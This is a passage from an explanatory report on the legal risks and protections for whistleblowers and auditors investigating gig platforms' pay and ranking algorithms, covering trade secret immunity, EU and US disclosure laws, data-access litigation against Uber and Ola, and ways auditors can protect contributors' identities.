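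The immunity covers contractors and consultants as well as employees. Companies must mention it in contracts that govern confidential information, as PolicyRisk explains. If a worker's contract leaves it out, the company cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from that worker under the DTSA. The immunity does not excuse breaking into a system to get the material.

A whistleblower may still have to defend a lawsuit before benefiting from the immunity. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. The judge refused to dismiss the case because the court did not yet have evidence of what the documents contained or how the employee planned to use them.

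The immunity also applies only to trade secret law, so a company can still sue for breach of an NDA. American courts often refuse to enforce an NDA against someone reporting a crime to the government, but they consider how much the person took. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011), the Ninth Circuit ruled against an employee who had copied about 11 gigabytes of files while preparing a fraud case, because that was far more than the case could justify. A manager who takes the four pages that set out the pay rule has a better defence than one who downloads the whole shared drive.

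### Securities law and California's AI law

A separate American rule helps insiders whose evidence concerns investors. Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, forbids anyone to hinder reports to the agency of possible securities violations, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce an NDA. In 2023 the SEC fined the investment firm D. E. Shaw $10 million over agreements that barred staff from disclosing confidential information and made no exception for whistleblowers.

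An unfair pay formula does not itself violate securities law, but it could be evidence of a violation if, for example, the platform had told shareholders that drivers' pay was rising when its own records showed the opposite. The rule protects only communication with the SEC. The Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that the retaliation protections in the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law behind the rule, also cover only people who have reported to the SEC, so an employee who goes straight to a newspaper does not qualify.

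California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, protects only employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that train the most computationally demanding AI models. These companies may not retaliate against them for reporting a catastrophic risk or a breach of the Act, or use contracts to stop them from reporting it. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The protection covers only reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate.

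An engineer who found that a delivery app underpaid couriers would meet none of the law's conditions for protection. California's older whistleblower law would be more useful, because it protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to a public body or a manager. Like the newer law, it does not cover leaks to the press.

### The European exceptions

European law is more open to publication. Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive requires courts to reject a company's claim if the person acquired, used or disclosed the secret:

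- to exercise freedom of expression and information;
- to reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity, if they acted to protect the general public interest;
- as a worker informing their representatives, where the representatives legitimately needed the information to do their job;
- to protect another legitimate interest recognised in law.

"Misconduct" and "wrongdoing" are broader than the DTSA's "violation of law", and the directive does not require the person to go to an official. The DTSA has no equivalent of the directive's exception for workers' representatives. That exception would fit a courier who showed the platform's rules to a union negotiating over pay. It fits the manager less well, because the couriers' union does not represent managers. It covers only disclosure to the representatives, so a union that then published the rules would need one of the other exceptions.

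The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, gave insiders further support in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023). Raphaël Halet, an employee of the accounting firm PwC, had given a journalist 14 corporate tax returns and two letters. The returns revealed nothing illegal, but they contributed to a public debate about tax avoidance by multinational companies. PwC dismissed him, and a Luxembourg court fined him €1,000. The European court found that his conviction violated his freedom of expression. A leaked pay formula that was lawful but harmed thousands of couriers might deserve similar protection. However, courts decide such cases individually, and Halet's ruling came more than eight years after his dismissal.

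The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 offers a more predictable route. It covers self-employed people as well as employees, and it protects union representatives who advise them. But it applies only to breaches of EU law in listed areas. These include data protection and consumer protection, but not working conditions in general. Member states can go further in their own laws.

The directive lets someone go public after reporting to an authority, whether or not they reported internally first, if nobody takes appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. A person who told the data protection authority about unlawful location tracking on 1 March could normally publish after 1 June if the authority had done nothing. They could publish immediately if they reasonably believed there was an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or if reporting to the authority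 would risk retaliation or had little chance of working, for example because the company might destroy the evidence.

The disclosure is also lawful under trade secret law if the person meets these conditions and reasonably believed that disclosing was necessary to reveal the breach. An NDA or an arbitration clause cannot remove the protection. As under the DTSA, someone who commits a crime to get the documents remains liable for that crime.

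Since 2 August 2026 the directive has also covered breaches of the AI Act. A platform would breach the Act, for example, if it analysed couriers' faces to infer their emotions at work, which has been banned since February 2025 except for medical or safety reasons. However, the Act's duties take effect in stages, and a platform cannot breach a duty before it applies. Most of the duties for systems that assign or monitor work are among the later ones.

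### When can a court stop publication?

In the United States, a journalist or union that receives a leak often has stronger legal protection than the person who sent it. The First Amendment makes courts very reluctant to ban publication in advance (a "prior restraint"), and it can also protect a publisher from damages afterwards.

The leading case on damages is *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), which arose from a pay dispute. In 1993 someone secretly recorded a phone call between two officials of a Pennsylvania teachers' union, one of whom talked about blowing off school board members' porches. Jack Yocum, who led a local taxpayers' group, found the tape in his mailbox and gave it to Fred Vopper, a radio host, who broadcast it. The officials sued both men under wiretapping law. The Supreme Court ruled for Yocum and Vopper because they had played no part in the illegal recording, had obtained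 the tape lawfully, and had disclosed something of public concern.

This reasoning would seem to protect a union that received pay rules anonymously, but the Court expressly left open whether it applies to trade secrets. The majority also needed the votes of Justice Stephen Breyer and another justice. Breyer's separate opinion for the two of them stressed the threat of violence on the tape, and leaked pay formulas would rarely contain such a threat.

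In *Ford Motor Company v. Lane* (1999), a federal judge refused to stop Robert Lane from publishing internal Ford documents on his website about the company, although she thought he had probably broken Michigan's trade secret law. Lane had received the documents from Ford employees and had no confidentiality agreement with Ford. The judge held that neither Ford's commercial interests nor his alleged misconduct justified a prior restraint. Ford could still have sought damages.

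California's Supreme Court took a different view in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003). Andrew Bunner had republished a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The court assumed that he knew, or should have known, that someone had obtained the underlying secret improperly, and held that a judge could ban him from publishing it without violating the First Amendment. It distinguished *Bartnicki* partly because the technical details were not a matter of public concern. In 2004 a lower court lifted the ban because the program had spread so widely that the information was probably no longer secret.

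*Bunner* matters to auditors because many platforms have their headquarters in California. A union there should have a much better argument for publishing the rule that cuts couriers' pay than the code that applies it. The public has an obvious interest in the rule, while most of the code would mainly help competitors.

How the publisher obtained the documents also matters. A union that finds the rules in its mailbox is a passive recipient, like Yocum, but one that asks a manager to copy them may be using improper means, by inducing a breach of confidence. If it also lends the manager a password or explains how to avoid detection, it is taking part in the acquisition.

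A publisher may be able to ask for material that someone has already taken. In 2019 a federal judge in New York dismissed the Democratic National Committee's claims against WikiLeaks, which had published documents that Russian hackers stole from the committee. The judge held that WikiLeaks could request stolen documents as long as it had not taken part in the theft. He also refused to let the committee avoid the First Amendment by calling the documents trade secrets. That decision doesn't bind other judges, and asking someone to take documents would be riskier.

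### Frances Haugen's disclosures

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before leaving in 2021. With help from the non-profit Whistleblower Aid, she filed at least eight complaints with the SEC alleging that Facebook had misled investors. She also gave documents to Congress and The Wall Street Journal, which began publishing its findings in September 2021.

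The documents included something an outside audit could hardly have established precisely: the points that Facebook had assigned to different reactions when ranking posts. At one stage a like was worth one point and a substantial comment 30. Leaving aside other adjustments, a post with 100 likes would score 100, while one with 20 likes and five substantial comments would score

20 + (5 × 30) = 170.

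The second post would rank higher even if all five comments were angry.

The DTSA immunity probably covered Haugen's confidential reports to the SEC but not her disclosures to the newspaper, so Facebook could have tried to sue her over those disclosures. It told the Senate that it would not retaliate against her for speaking to senators. This was narrower than a promise not to sue her, but Facebook is not known to have sued. A lawsuit would have drawn more attention to the documents, and Facebook would have had to argue that research on harm to teenagers deserved protection as a trade secret.

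Her complaints are not known to have led to any public SEC action against Meta. State attorneys general began investigating Instagram weeks after the disclosures, and dozens of them sued in 2023. Just before an August 2026 trial in a case brought by attorneys general, Meta asked for sanctions that would have barred a company whistleblower from testifying. Law360's *Meta Loses 'Hail Mary' Sanctions Bid On Eve Of AGs' Trial* reports that the judge refused, calling the request an attempt "to eliminate a strong witness".

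Haugen had left before she went public. Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge were still working at Meta as researchers when they and four former colleagues gave Congress internal documents about child safety in May 2025. The two men used pseudonyms. Meta told DeFriez in January 2026 that he was losing his job, and dismissed Sevedge in May. Their lawyers say this was retaliation, in a letter that Grassley (2026) forwarded to the company with a request for answers. They say both men had excellent performance reviews and that the reorganisation Meta gave as its reason affected nobody else on either man's team.

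The letter also describes how Meta could have identified them. Meta logged which employees opened each file, and some documents carried a code unique to the person who opened them. A newspaper had also asked the company to comment on an internal message sent to DeFriez personally.

These are the lawyers' allegations, and being able to identify someone does not prove that the company acted on it. After the newspaper coverage of September 2025, DeFriez's manager reportedly told him that human resources had been monitoring him for seven months because of his complaints about internal censorship. If so, the monitoring began before he went to Congress, which complicates the lawyers' account. Meta may already have considered him a troublemaker because of those complaints.

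### The arbitration against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, faced a private arbitration. The company dismissed her in August 2017, and two weeks later she signed a severance agreement with non-disparagement and arbitration clauses. Her memoir, *Careless People*, came out in March 2025. She says the company detected when teenage girls deleted selfies and then showed them ads for beauty products. Meta disputes the book.

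Meta began the arbitration on 7 March 2025, and an emergency arbitrator ruled five days later. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Wynn-Williams did not attend the hearing and that, according to her later lawsuit, Meta had sent the notice to an email address she had not used in years. The order forbids her to promote the book or make "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about Meta. Meta told Fortune (2025) that the ruling confirmed the book was "false and defamatory". But according to her complaint, the order applies whether or not she believes her statements are true, and no tribunal has yet found that anything in the book breached the clause.

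The order did not stop the publisher. Macmillan argued that the severance agreement did not bind it, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Wins Halt to Promotion of Tell-All Book by Ex-Employee* (2025), and the arbitrator accepted that he had no authority to ban publication. The book became a bestseller while its author could not discuss it. Ford could not get the kind of order against Lane, who had signed nothing, that Meta got against her.

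The financial risk is considerable. Meta is seeking $50,000 for each breach of the clause. Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* puts her severance payment at $780,000, so 16 breaches would cost

16 × $50,000 = $800,000,

more than she received. In May 2026 she sat silently through a panel at the Hay Festival in Wales. Meta asked the arbitrator to penalise her anyway, because she had appeared alongside its critics. In a newspaper essay that Wilkins (2026), in *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets*, quotes, she wrote: "You start to rehearse sentences before you say them."

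Wynn-Williams sued Meta in a California federal court in June 2026, asking it to cancel the order and the severance agreement. She says she signed under duress (Ortutay, 2026, *‘Careless People’ author claims Meta surveilled her for a year*). Meta says she accepted a large payment and is using the courts to sell books. She also argues that the order is an unlawful prior restraint and that Meta broke public promises not to enforce such agreements over misconduct at work. The free-speech argument faces a serious obstacle because people can give up some of their right to speak by contract. The promises may help her more with what she wrote about harassment than with what she wrote about China or advertising.

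She had reported to the SEC in April 2024, almost a year before the book appeared. Reporting first did not stop Meta from acting against the book, and it would not have protected Haugen's disclosures to the press if Facebook had sued. The two women may have been treated differently largely because of the severance agreement, which let Meta use a quick private procedure and claim a fixed sum for each breach. The difference also reflects Facebook's choice not to pursue Haugen.

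The order still bound Wynn-Williams when she gave the Orwell Lecture in London on 26 November 2026, according to Political Quarterly's *The Modern Memory Hole*. The full arbitration hearing had been due in October, but by early December neither an outcome nor a decision on her request to cancel the order had been reported.

The British government has announced a ban on NDAs that cover up harassment or discrimination. *Emily Maitlis’s diary* (Maitlis, 2026) reports that it will begin in January. In her lecture, Wynn-Williams asked for the ban to cover existing agreements and for protection for technology workers who want to warn the public about AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026). As announced, the ban would not release an engineer from an NDA that covered a pay formula, unless the formula was discriminatory.

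## Can trade secrecy be used to withhold the data an audit needs?

Companies use trade secrecy to refuse requests for information far more often than to sue the people who publish it. No platform is known to have sued an outside auditor for infringing a trade secret in its pay or ranking system. The closest cases are Volkswagen's suit against three academics and Proctorio's against Ian Linkletter, which relied partly on the related law of confidence. But Uber, Lyft, the ride-hailing company Ola and the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet have argued in court that secrecy entitled them to withhold information that people had requested under a disclosure law. Court cases are a rough measure of how often companies do either, because threatening letters rarely become public and few people sue when a company turns down their request. Still, companies have a reason to prefer refusing a request,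 which costs very little, to filing a lawsuit, which is expensive and draws attention to the findings.

Whether a company can use trade secrecy to refuse a request depends largely on what the person asks for. A company can hardly claim that a driver's own trips and payments are secret from that driver. It has a better argument for withholding the rule it used to calculate a payment or issue a fraud warning based on those trips.

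### The Amsterdam cases against Uber and Ola

Uber and Ola both ran their European businesses through Dutch companies, so British drivers could sue them in Amsterdam under the GDPR. Worker Info Exchange and the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) supported three cases. In one, ten Uber drivers asked for the company's internal notes, profiles and "tags" about them, their passenger ratings, and information about how it set prices. In another, three drivers asked Ola about their "earnings profiles" and "fraud probability scores". The third, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber, Ola found to violate drivers' rights*, involved four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed.

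The first rulings came in March 2021. Uber argued that the drivers were abusing their right of access by seeking data to use as evidence against the company and to strengthen their bargaining position. The district court disagreed. BDK Advokati's *Dutch court clarifies the limits to the right of access* explains that people may have such aims as long as they also want to check that the company is handling their data lawfully. This matters to unions planning an audit, since they will almost always have other aims too. The position may change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies refuse requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data.

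The Uber drivers still lost most of their case in 2021, for reasons that had little to do with trade secrets. The court considered some requests too general, treated the staff's notes as opinions rather than personal data, and thought automated ride allocation did not affect drivers significantly enough to require an explanation. Uber had to provide passengers' ratings without the passengers' names, but WageIndicator's *March 2021* lists the profiles, the tags and the pricing system among the things Uber could withhold. Ola had to disclose more. Eurofound's *Ola does not need to provide further information or data to drivers* reports that this included the information used to create the earnings profiles and fraud scores.

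The drivers appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled mostly in their favour in all three cases. Secrecy had become a central issue because both companies argued that their fraud detection methods were trade secrets and that explaining them would help people evade them. According to Fountain Court Chambers (2023), whose author had advised the drivers' lawyer, the court found this secrecy disproportionate when weighed against the harm of dismissing or disciplining workers without an explanation.

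Dutch law lets a company refuse a request when that is necessary and proportionate to protect the rights of others, and Uber and Ola relied on this exception. The judges did not deny that the companies had secrets. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the rulings, Metikoš (2023) explains that the court rejected a total refusal because the companies could describe their systems in part and still protect what was valuable. They had to disclose the factors behind a decision and roughly how much each one counted, in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons. If the same standard applied to Glovo's excellence score, the company might have to tell a courier that customer ratings made up about a third of it, but not hand over the code.

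Uber had supplied some of the data as PDF files, which are hard to analyse in bulk. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the court did not accept PDFs as a machine-readable format and gave Uber one month to comply.

The right to an explanation covered only fully automated decisions. Uber said its staff had reviewed the closures, but the judges considered those reviews little more than symbolic. Metikoš criticises the limit because an algorithm can be decisive even when a person makes the final decision. He notes that Austria's data protection authority granted a request in such a case in 2020. Under the limit, a platform that employs reviewers with real authority may avoid explaining its algorithm without invoking trade secrecy.

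Winning the appeal did not get every driver an explanation. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had failed to comply with the order for two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* says that Uber had provided more information about its human reviews, which the appeal judges had already dismissed, but nothing meaningful about the automated part of the decision. It was still citing security and trade secrets. The judge wrote that Uber might be holding some of it back on purpose, to avoid revealing how it runs its business and makes money. The penalty was €4,000 a day, so the total represents

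€584,000 ÷ €4,000 = 146 days

of non-compliance. The union was on the drivers' side, but a news report, Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023), gives the same account and adds that the court considered Uber's explanation to a third driver sufficient. Uber could evidently explain a deactivation to a court's satisfaction when it chose to.

Drivers who get an incomplete answer can also complain to a data protection authority. The €825 million fine that the Dutch authority imposed on Uber in August 2026 began that way. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group, helped French drivers request data about the algorithms that affected them, which eventually led to the investigation. A collective complaint from more than 170 drivers followed in 2020. Uber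 denies ever automating permanent deactivations and has appealed. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reported in October 2026 that there was no final ruling.

### Who decides whether a secret outweighs an explanation?

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union set out what a company must do when it thinks explaining an automated decision would reveal a trade secret. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy. When she asked how it had reached this result, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that indicated very good credit. It said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and that trade secrecy protected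 the rest.

An expert working for the Vienna court thought CK should receive the formula, the value given to each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. The EU judges required less. They held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a bare formula nor a description of every step would be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be.

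Even such a modest explanation could help an audit. Take the Florence courier whose marks produced a Glovo score of 3.38 under the simplified formula. Glovo might explain that a customer rating of 4 instead of 3 would have raised the score to 3.71. Because the score is a weighted sum, anyone could then work out the weight of customer ratings:

(3.71 − 3.38) ÷ (4 − 3) = 0.33.

Couriers who pooled similar explanations for the other three items would have the whole formula, so a company could reasonably object that it was revealing a secret one piece at a time.

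The court's procedure for such an objection works as follows:

1. The person asks for an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects them.
2. If the company believes that part of the answer is a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. It cannot simply refuse.
3. The authority or court examines the information and weighs the person's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.
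4. It decides how much the person may see. This can be all of the disputed information or only part of it, but secrecy should not lead to a refusal to provide any information at all.

The judges also ruled out an Austrian provision that normally denied access when it would compromise a business secret, because a country may not decide the outcome of this balancing in advance.

The main gain for workers is that somebody other than the company examines the trade secrecy claim. An authority with the real scoring data might also notice when the company's explanation does not match it, which seems to have been CK's problem. But the authority could see everything and still leave a courier with a one-page summary, and the courier's union would have no right to see more. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* notes that the ruling leaves open when and how companies should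 consult the authorities, and that it adds to the authorities' workload. That is a practical worry, given that the Italian authority turned away the first Glovo report.

The Platform Work Directive will help workers in countries that have implemented it, because it gives them a right to know the main parameters and their weights even when a decision is not fully automated. Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work*, published in March 2026, proposes that platforms also keep a public register of their algorithms that rates the importance of each input. The group suggests that collective agreements could give workers further details in confidence if necessary. Confidential access would help a union negotiate, but the union could not publish what it learned.

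### What drivers' own data made possible

Raw data can support an audit even if the company never explains its algorithm. The 2025 study of Uber's pay in Britain is the best example. The drivers' files included each driver's hours as well as Uber's cut of each fare, so Binns and colleagues could compare hourly pay before and after Uber introduced variable pricing.

How far pay fell depends on whether waiting time counts as work. A British employment tribunal counted the time drivers spend logged in and waiting for a trip, and the UK Supreme Court upheld that view in 2021. Uber pays drivers only from the moment they accept a trip. With waiting time included, average pay fell from £22.20 an hour in the year before variable pricing to £19.06 in the year after, a drop of 14 percent. Without it, average pay fell 3 percent, from £37.01 to £35.91. These figures allow for inflation but not for drivers'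 costs, such as fuel and insurance.

Most of the fall therefore came from longer waits between trips, which cost Uber almost nothing. Of the 114 drivers with records for the whole two years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards. The researchers also found that Uber tended to take a larger share of the fare on expensive trips, which a driver could not have discovered from a weekly average alone.

When earlier press reports said Uber took cuts as high as 47 percent, the company replied that this was "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that its share had been stable for years. The study supports this reply, but only for the average. Around the end of 2024, Uber began showing drivers their weekly average, but not its share of each trip.

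Binns and colleagues caution that the fall in hourly pay may not be entirely due to the new pricing system, because demand, traffic and the number of drivers were changing at the same time. The volunteers may also have had more trouble with Uber than most of its roughly 100,000 British drivers. The changes in Uber's share of individual fares are easier to attribute to the system, because that share had previously been fixed.

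Each driver's data request typically produced 40 to 45 files with no common trip number, and the researchers report that Worker Info Exchange often needed lawyers and complaints to regulators to get any response. These obstacles can exhaust a small union even if the platform never wins an argument about trade secrets.

### Researcher access under the Digital Services Act

Academics who study social media in Europe can also seek data without recruiting users. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms and search engines to give data to researchers. It applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has formally designated, such as X, Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn. Article 40 is of little use for auditing pay. The Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that Uber provides a transport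 service, which probably puts its ride-hailing business outside the Act, and the Commission is not known to have designated any major delivery app.

The Act treats public and internal data differently. Researchers can ask a platform directly for data that anyone can see on its site, such as public posts and their share counts. They may work for a non-profit or a university. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, be able to protect the data, and use it only to study "systemic risks" in the EU, which include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, children or fundamental rights. A group like CCDH could plausibly qualify.

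Only "vetted" researchers can obtain internal data, for example on how a platform ranks posts. They must belong to a research organisation, usually a university, and show that they need the data for their project. They apply to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, but the coordinator in the EU country where the platform is based decides. For many American companies, that country is Ireland. Researchers have been able to apply since 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect.

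A platform that receives a request for internal data has 15 days to ask the regulator to change the request. The platform can ask for a change if it does not have the data, or if access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, "in particular trade secrets". It must then propose another way of meeting the request, and the regulator has 15 days to decide. According to the Act's preamble, a platform's commercial interests should not lead to a refusal of data that the research needs.

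Suppose researchers want to know whether an app shows more self-harm videos to teenagers than to adults, and ask for the weights in its ranking formula. The platform could instead offer each video's ranking score, or let the researchers examine the weights on a secure computer from which they can't export data. Either might answer their question. As in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, someone other than the company decides what it must disclose, but here the platform has a deadline and must suggest an alternative.

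Vetted researchers commit to publishing their results for free within a reasonable time. They must protect personal data and meet the confidentiality conditions of their access, so they might be able to report that teenagers saw twice as many of the videos but not the weight that caused it. The Act does not give platforms a veto over the findings.

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, its first fine under the Act. One breach concerned researchers' access to public data. X's terms barred even eligible researchers from collecting it independently, for instance by scraping, and the Commission found that X's application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. The other two concerned the blue tick that users could buy and X's library of advertisements. X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court in February 2026. In October 2025 the Commission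 had also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made it too difficult for researchers to get public data.

X had tried to use a similar ban on scraping to recover tens of millions of dollars from CCDH in the United States, but in the EU, applying the ban to qualified researchers became part of the reason for a fine. These findings all concern public data. No regulator is known to have ruled publicly on a trade secret objection to a request for internal data, and such an objection will be the harder test of Article 40.

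### Public records in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the GDPR's right of access. California's privacy law comes closest. It has let workers, including contractors, request their personal data since 2023. From January 2027, the state's rules will also let people ask how an automated system made certain significant decisions, including some about work and pay. But the rules do not require a business to reveal trade secrets in its answer. They also do not require it to submit the disputed material to an authority, as *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* does.

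Auditors can sometimes get the data from a government instead. Cities and states often require ride-hailing companies to report on their trips, and public records laws let anyone request government records. The companies may then sue to stop the release.

*Lyft v. City of Seattle* (2018) concerned quarterly reports that Seattle required from Lyft and Uber, which included the share of rides starting and ending in each ZIP code. In 2016 a man in Texas requested the reports from the city. The companies said the reports were trade secrets because a competitor could use them to see where demand was strongest, and a trial judge permanently barred the city from releasing them.

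Washington's Supreme Court accepted that the reports could be trade secrets but overturned the ban on releasing them, because the trial judge had applied the ordinary test for a court order instead of the stricter one in the state's public records law. Under that law, proving that a record contains trade secrets is not enough to block its release. The company must also show that disclosure would clearly not be in the public interest and would cause substantial and irreparable damage. The court sent the case back for the judge to apply that test.

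Federal law favours companies more. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a newspaper wanted to know how much each shop received from the federal food stamp programme. The US Supreme Court held that the government could withhold business information that companies normally keep private, at least when the government had assured them of privacy. The companies did not have to show that disclosure would cause them substantial competitive harm. A pay formula that a platform gave to a federal agency on those terms would probably stay secret.

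Governments can avoid these disputes by deciding in advance to publish the data. New York City's taxi regulator releases a record of each Uber and Lyft trip that includes the passenger's base fare and the driver's pay. If the fare was $30 and the driver received $21, anyone can calculate that 30 percent of the fare did not go to the driver. The companies continue to compete in New York, which weakens any claim that such figures must be secret elsewhere. But the records do not identify drivers, even by a code, so they cannot be used to check whether the same drivers lose out week after week, which the Shipt audit could do. California's regulator moved partway toward publication in 2020, when it stopped presuming that ride-hailing companies' annual reports were confidential.

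### Evidence that can be used in court but not published

Discovery in an American lawsuit can give a party access to material that is not in any public record. A union suing over pay, for example, could demand the company's pay formula. The company cannot refuse merely because the formula is a trade secret, since federal law recognises no absolute privilege for trade secrets. But it can ask the judge for a protective order restricting who sees the formula and how they use it.

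A strict protective order may allow only the union's lawyers and an outside expert to see the formula. They can use it to argue the case, but they cannot show it to the union's members, and they usually have to return or destroy their copies when the case ends. Breaking the order can be contempt of court. A researcher who serves as the expert might learn exactly how the platform cuts pay but be unable to write a paper about it.

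The First Amendment offers little help with this. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the leader of a small religious group sued two newspapers for defamation. The newspapers obtained an order for the group's donor and membership information, but the court barred them from publishing it. The US Supreme Court upheld the ban because the newspapers had access to the information only through the court's procedures. They could still publish the same facts if they learned them from another source.

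A company needs a stronger reason to keep material sealed as a lawsuit advances, because the public has a right to see most of what the parties file to support their main arguments and what they present at trial. In September 2023 the FTC sued Amazon over its treatment of sellers and competitors, with large parts of the complaint blacked out. A fuller version released that November described an algorithm called Project Nessie. The agency alleged that Amazon had used it to predict when other shops would follow its price increases, and had made more than $1 billion from it. Amazon said that the FTC had mischaracterised the tool and that it had stopped using it years earlier. But most lawsuits settle before trial, and the material exchanged in them usually stays private.

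A restricted look at an algorithm may not be enough to check it. Houston's school district used scores from the software company SAS to judge teachers and dismiss some of them. SAS treated its method as a trade secret and did not reveal it even to the district. The teachers' union sued, and its expert, who had limited access under a protective order, concluded that teachers could not meaningfully verify their scores. In 2017 a federal judge let the union go to trial on its claim that this violated the teachers' right to due process. He observed that a court could protect the secret and still stop the district from basing dismissals on it. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify. Couriers could not bring the same claim against Uber or DoorDash, because the constitutional right to due process binds only the government.

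## How can auditors lower their risk?

Auditors can make the people who took part harder to identify, but they often pay for this with weaker evidence.

### Collecting the data

Auditors can lower their risk by collecting less data, since they cannot leak records they don't have and no court can order them to hand those records over. The Shipt Calculator gathered little beyond workers' pay histories and the areas they worked in. That limited the harm a leak could do, but with so little data, Calacci and Pentland could not tell why V2 kept cutting the same shoppers' pay, because besides pay they knew only each person's location.

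Auditors need riskier data to answer some questions. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Gig Worker Needs and Advancing Policy Through Worker-Centered Data-Sharing*, interviewed 11 policy experts and ran workshops with 14 gig workers. Both groups wanted to know more about unpaid working time. Measuring it requires the start and end time of every job, and exact times can easily identify a worker.

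With FairFare, drivers don't have to ask passengers what they paid. An organiser told Calacci and colleagues that drivers "were being deactivated" over such conversations. Instead, a driver agrees to share data, links an Uber account and sees Uber's average, highest and lowest share of their own fares. The link runs through Argyle, a company that retrieves payroll records, so drivers must trust a second organisation. The researchers worried that Argyle might resell the data or that Uber might learn who was taking part. Argyle's terms don't require it to tell Uber, but the organiser said some drivers stayed wary even after the union repeatedly asked them to join. If Argyle's servers log in to Uber themselves, the design is also legally closer to Power Ventures than to a tool that runs on the driver's own computer.

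A Princeton University study of Uber's prices runs on participants' own computers. The study's *Privacy Policy* (Princeton University, 2026) describes a Chrome extension that searches for set rides for up to three weeks, while the participant is logged in to Uber, without booking them. It records prices, times and approximate location, but not passwords or payment details. It also clicks the button on Uber's site that requests a copy of the participant's data, which the participant later uploads. The researchers accept only people who have used their accounts for at least five rides in the past year, which avoids the objection X raised to Media Matters' test account.

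Uber could still treat automated searches as a breach of its terms and close an account. Princeton University's *Adult Consent Form* (2026), which covers the upload stage, discusses privacy in its section on risks but does not mention that Uber could act against participants. Losing an account would inconvenience these participants, who are passengers, but a driver could lose their income and should be told of that risk before agreeing to anything similar.

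Auditors also have to check that contributors are real, or a platform can dismiss the data as invented. For Gig2Gether, Hsieh and colleagues admitted 16 workers by invitation and asked them to show their work profiles on a video call, which would be impractical with thousands of people. A trip file downloaded from Uber is hard to fake, but they made uploading it optional to avoid putting drivers at risk of deactivation. One driver dropped out anyway, fearing that taking part would violate Uber's policies. Another withheld "political" stories because he could not post them anonymously. Yet drivers who wanted the tool to collect their data automatically raised no privacy concerns about linking their accounts, so it makes sense to let each person choose how much to share.

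### Storing it

FairFare stores names, contact details and account numbers separately from trip and pay records, and each driver can see only their own records. Only researchers had access to the full data in the Shipt Calculator. Organisers could download exports with a password, through links that expired after a few hours, so a forwarded link was less likely to cause a leak.

None of this stops a court order. Calacci and colleagues acknowledge that a platform could use a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, to find out who contributed. The best protection is to delete the names once the project no longer needs them, on a schedule set in advance. The timing matters because American law generally requires people to preserve relevant records once they can foresee a lawsuit, and courts can penalise those who destroy them. After deletion, however, researchers can no longer ask a driver about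 a strange payment, and if a driver wants to withdraw, nobody may be able to tell which records are theirs.

The schedule should also cover the end of the project, because a right to delete one's records is useful only while somebody maintains the system. By late 2024, more than 500 drivers across the United States had given FairFare data on over 800,000 rides. In July 2026, the Civic Tech Field Guide, an online directory, listed the tool as "put to rest".

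### How one trip can identify a driver

Removing names does not hide workers from a company that already holds the same records. The Shipt paper replaced shoppers' ID numbers with random ones, but it printed the date, value and tip of a few sample orders. Shipt could probably have found those shoppers by searching its own database for those amounts, though nothing suggests that it did.

Times and routes can be just as revealing. Suppose a union publishes drivers' records from Portland, Oregon, with a code number in place of each name. One row shows an evening trip to Cannon Beach, about an hour and a half away on the coast. If the platform handles 40,000 trips a day in Portland and one in 20,000 goes to Cannon Beach, its log for that day will contain about

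40,000 ÷ 20,000 = 2

such trips. If only one was in the evening, the company has found the driver. The same code appears beside all of that driver's other trips, so it has found those too. In FairFare's Colorado data, the average driver's history contained

76,625 ÷ 45 ≈ 1,700 trips.

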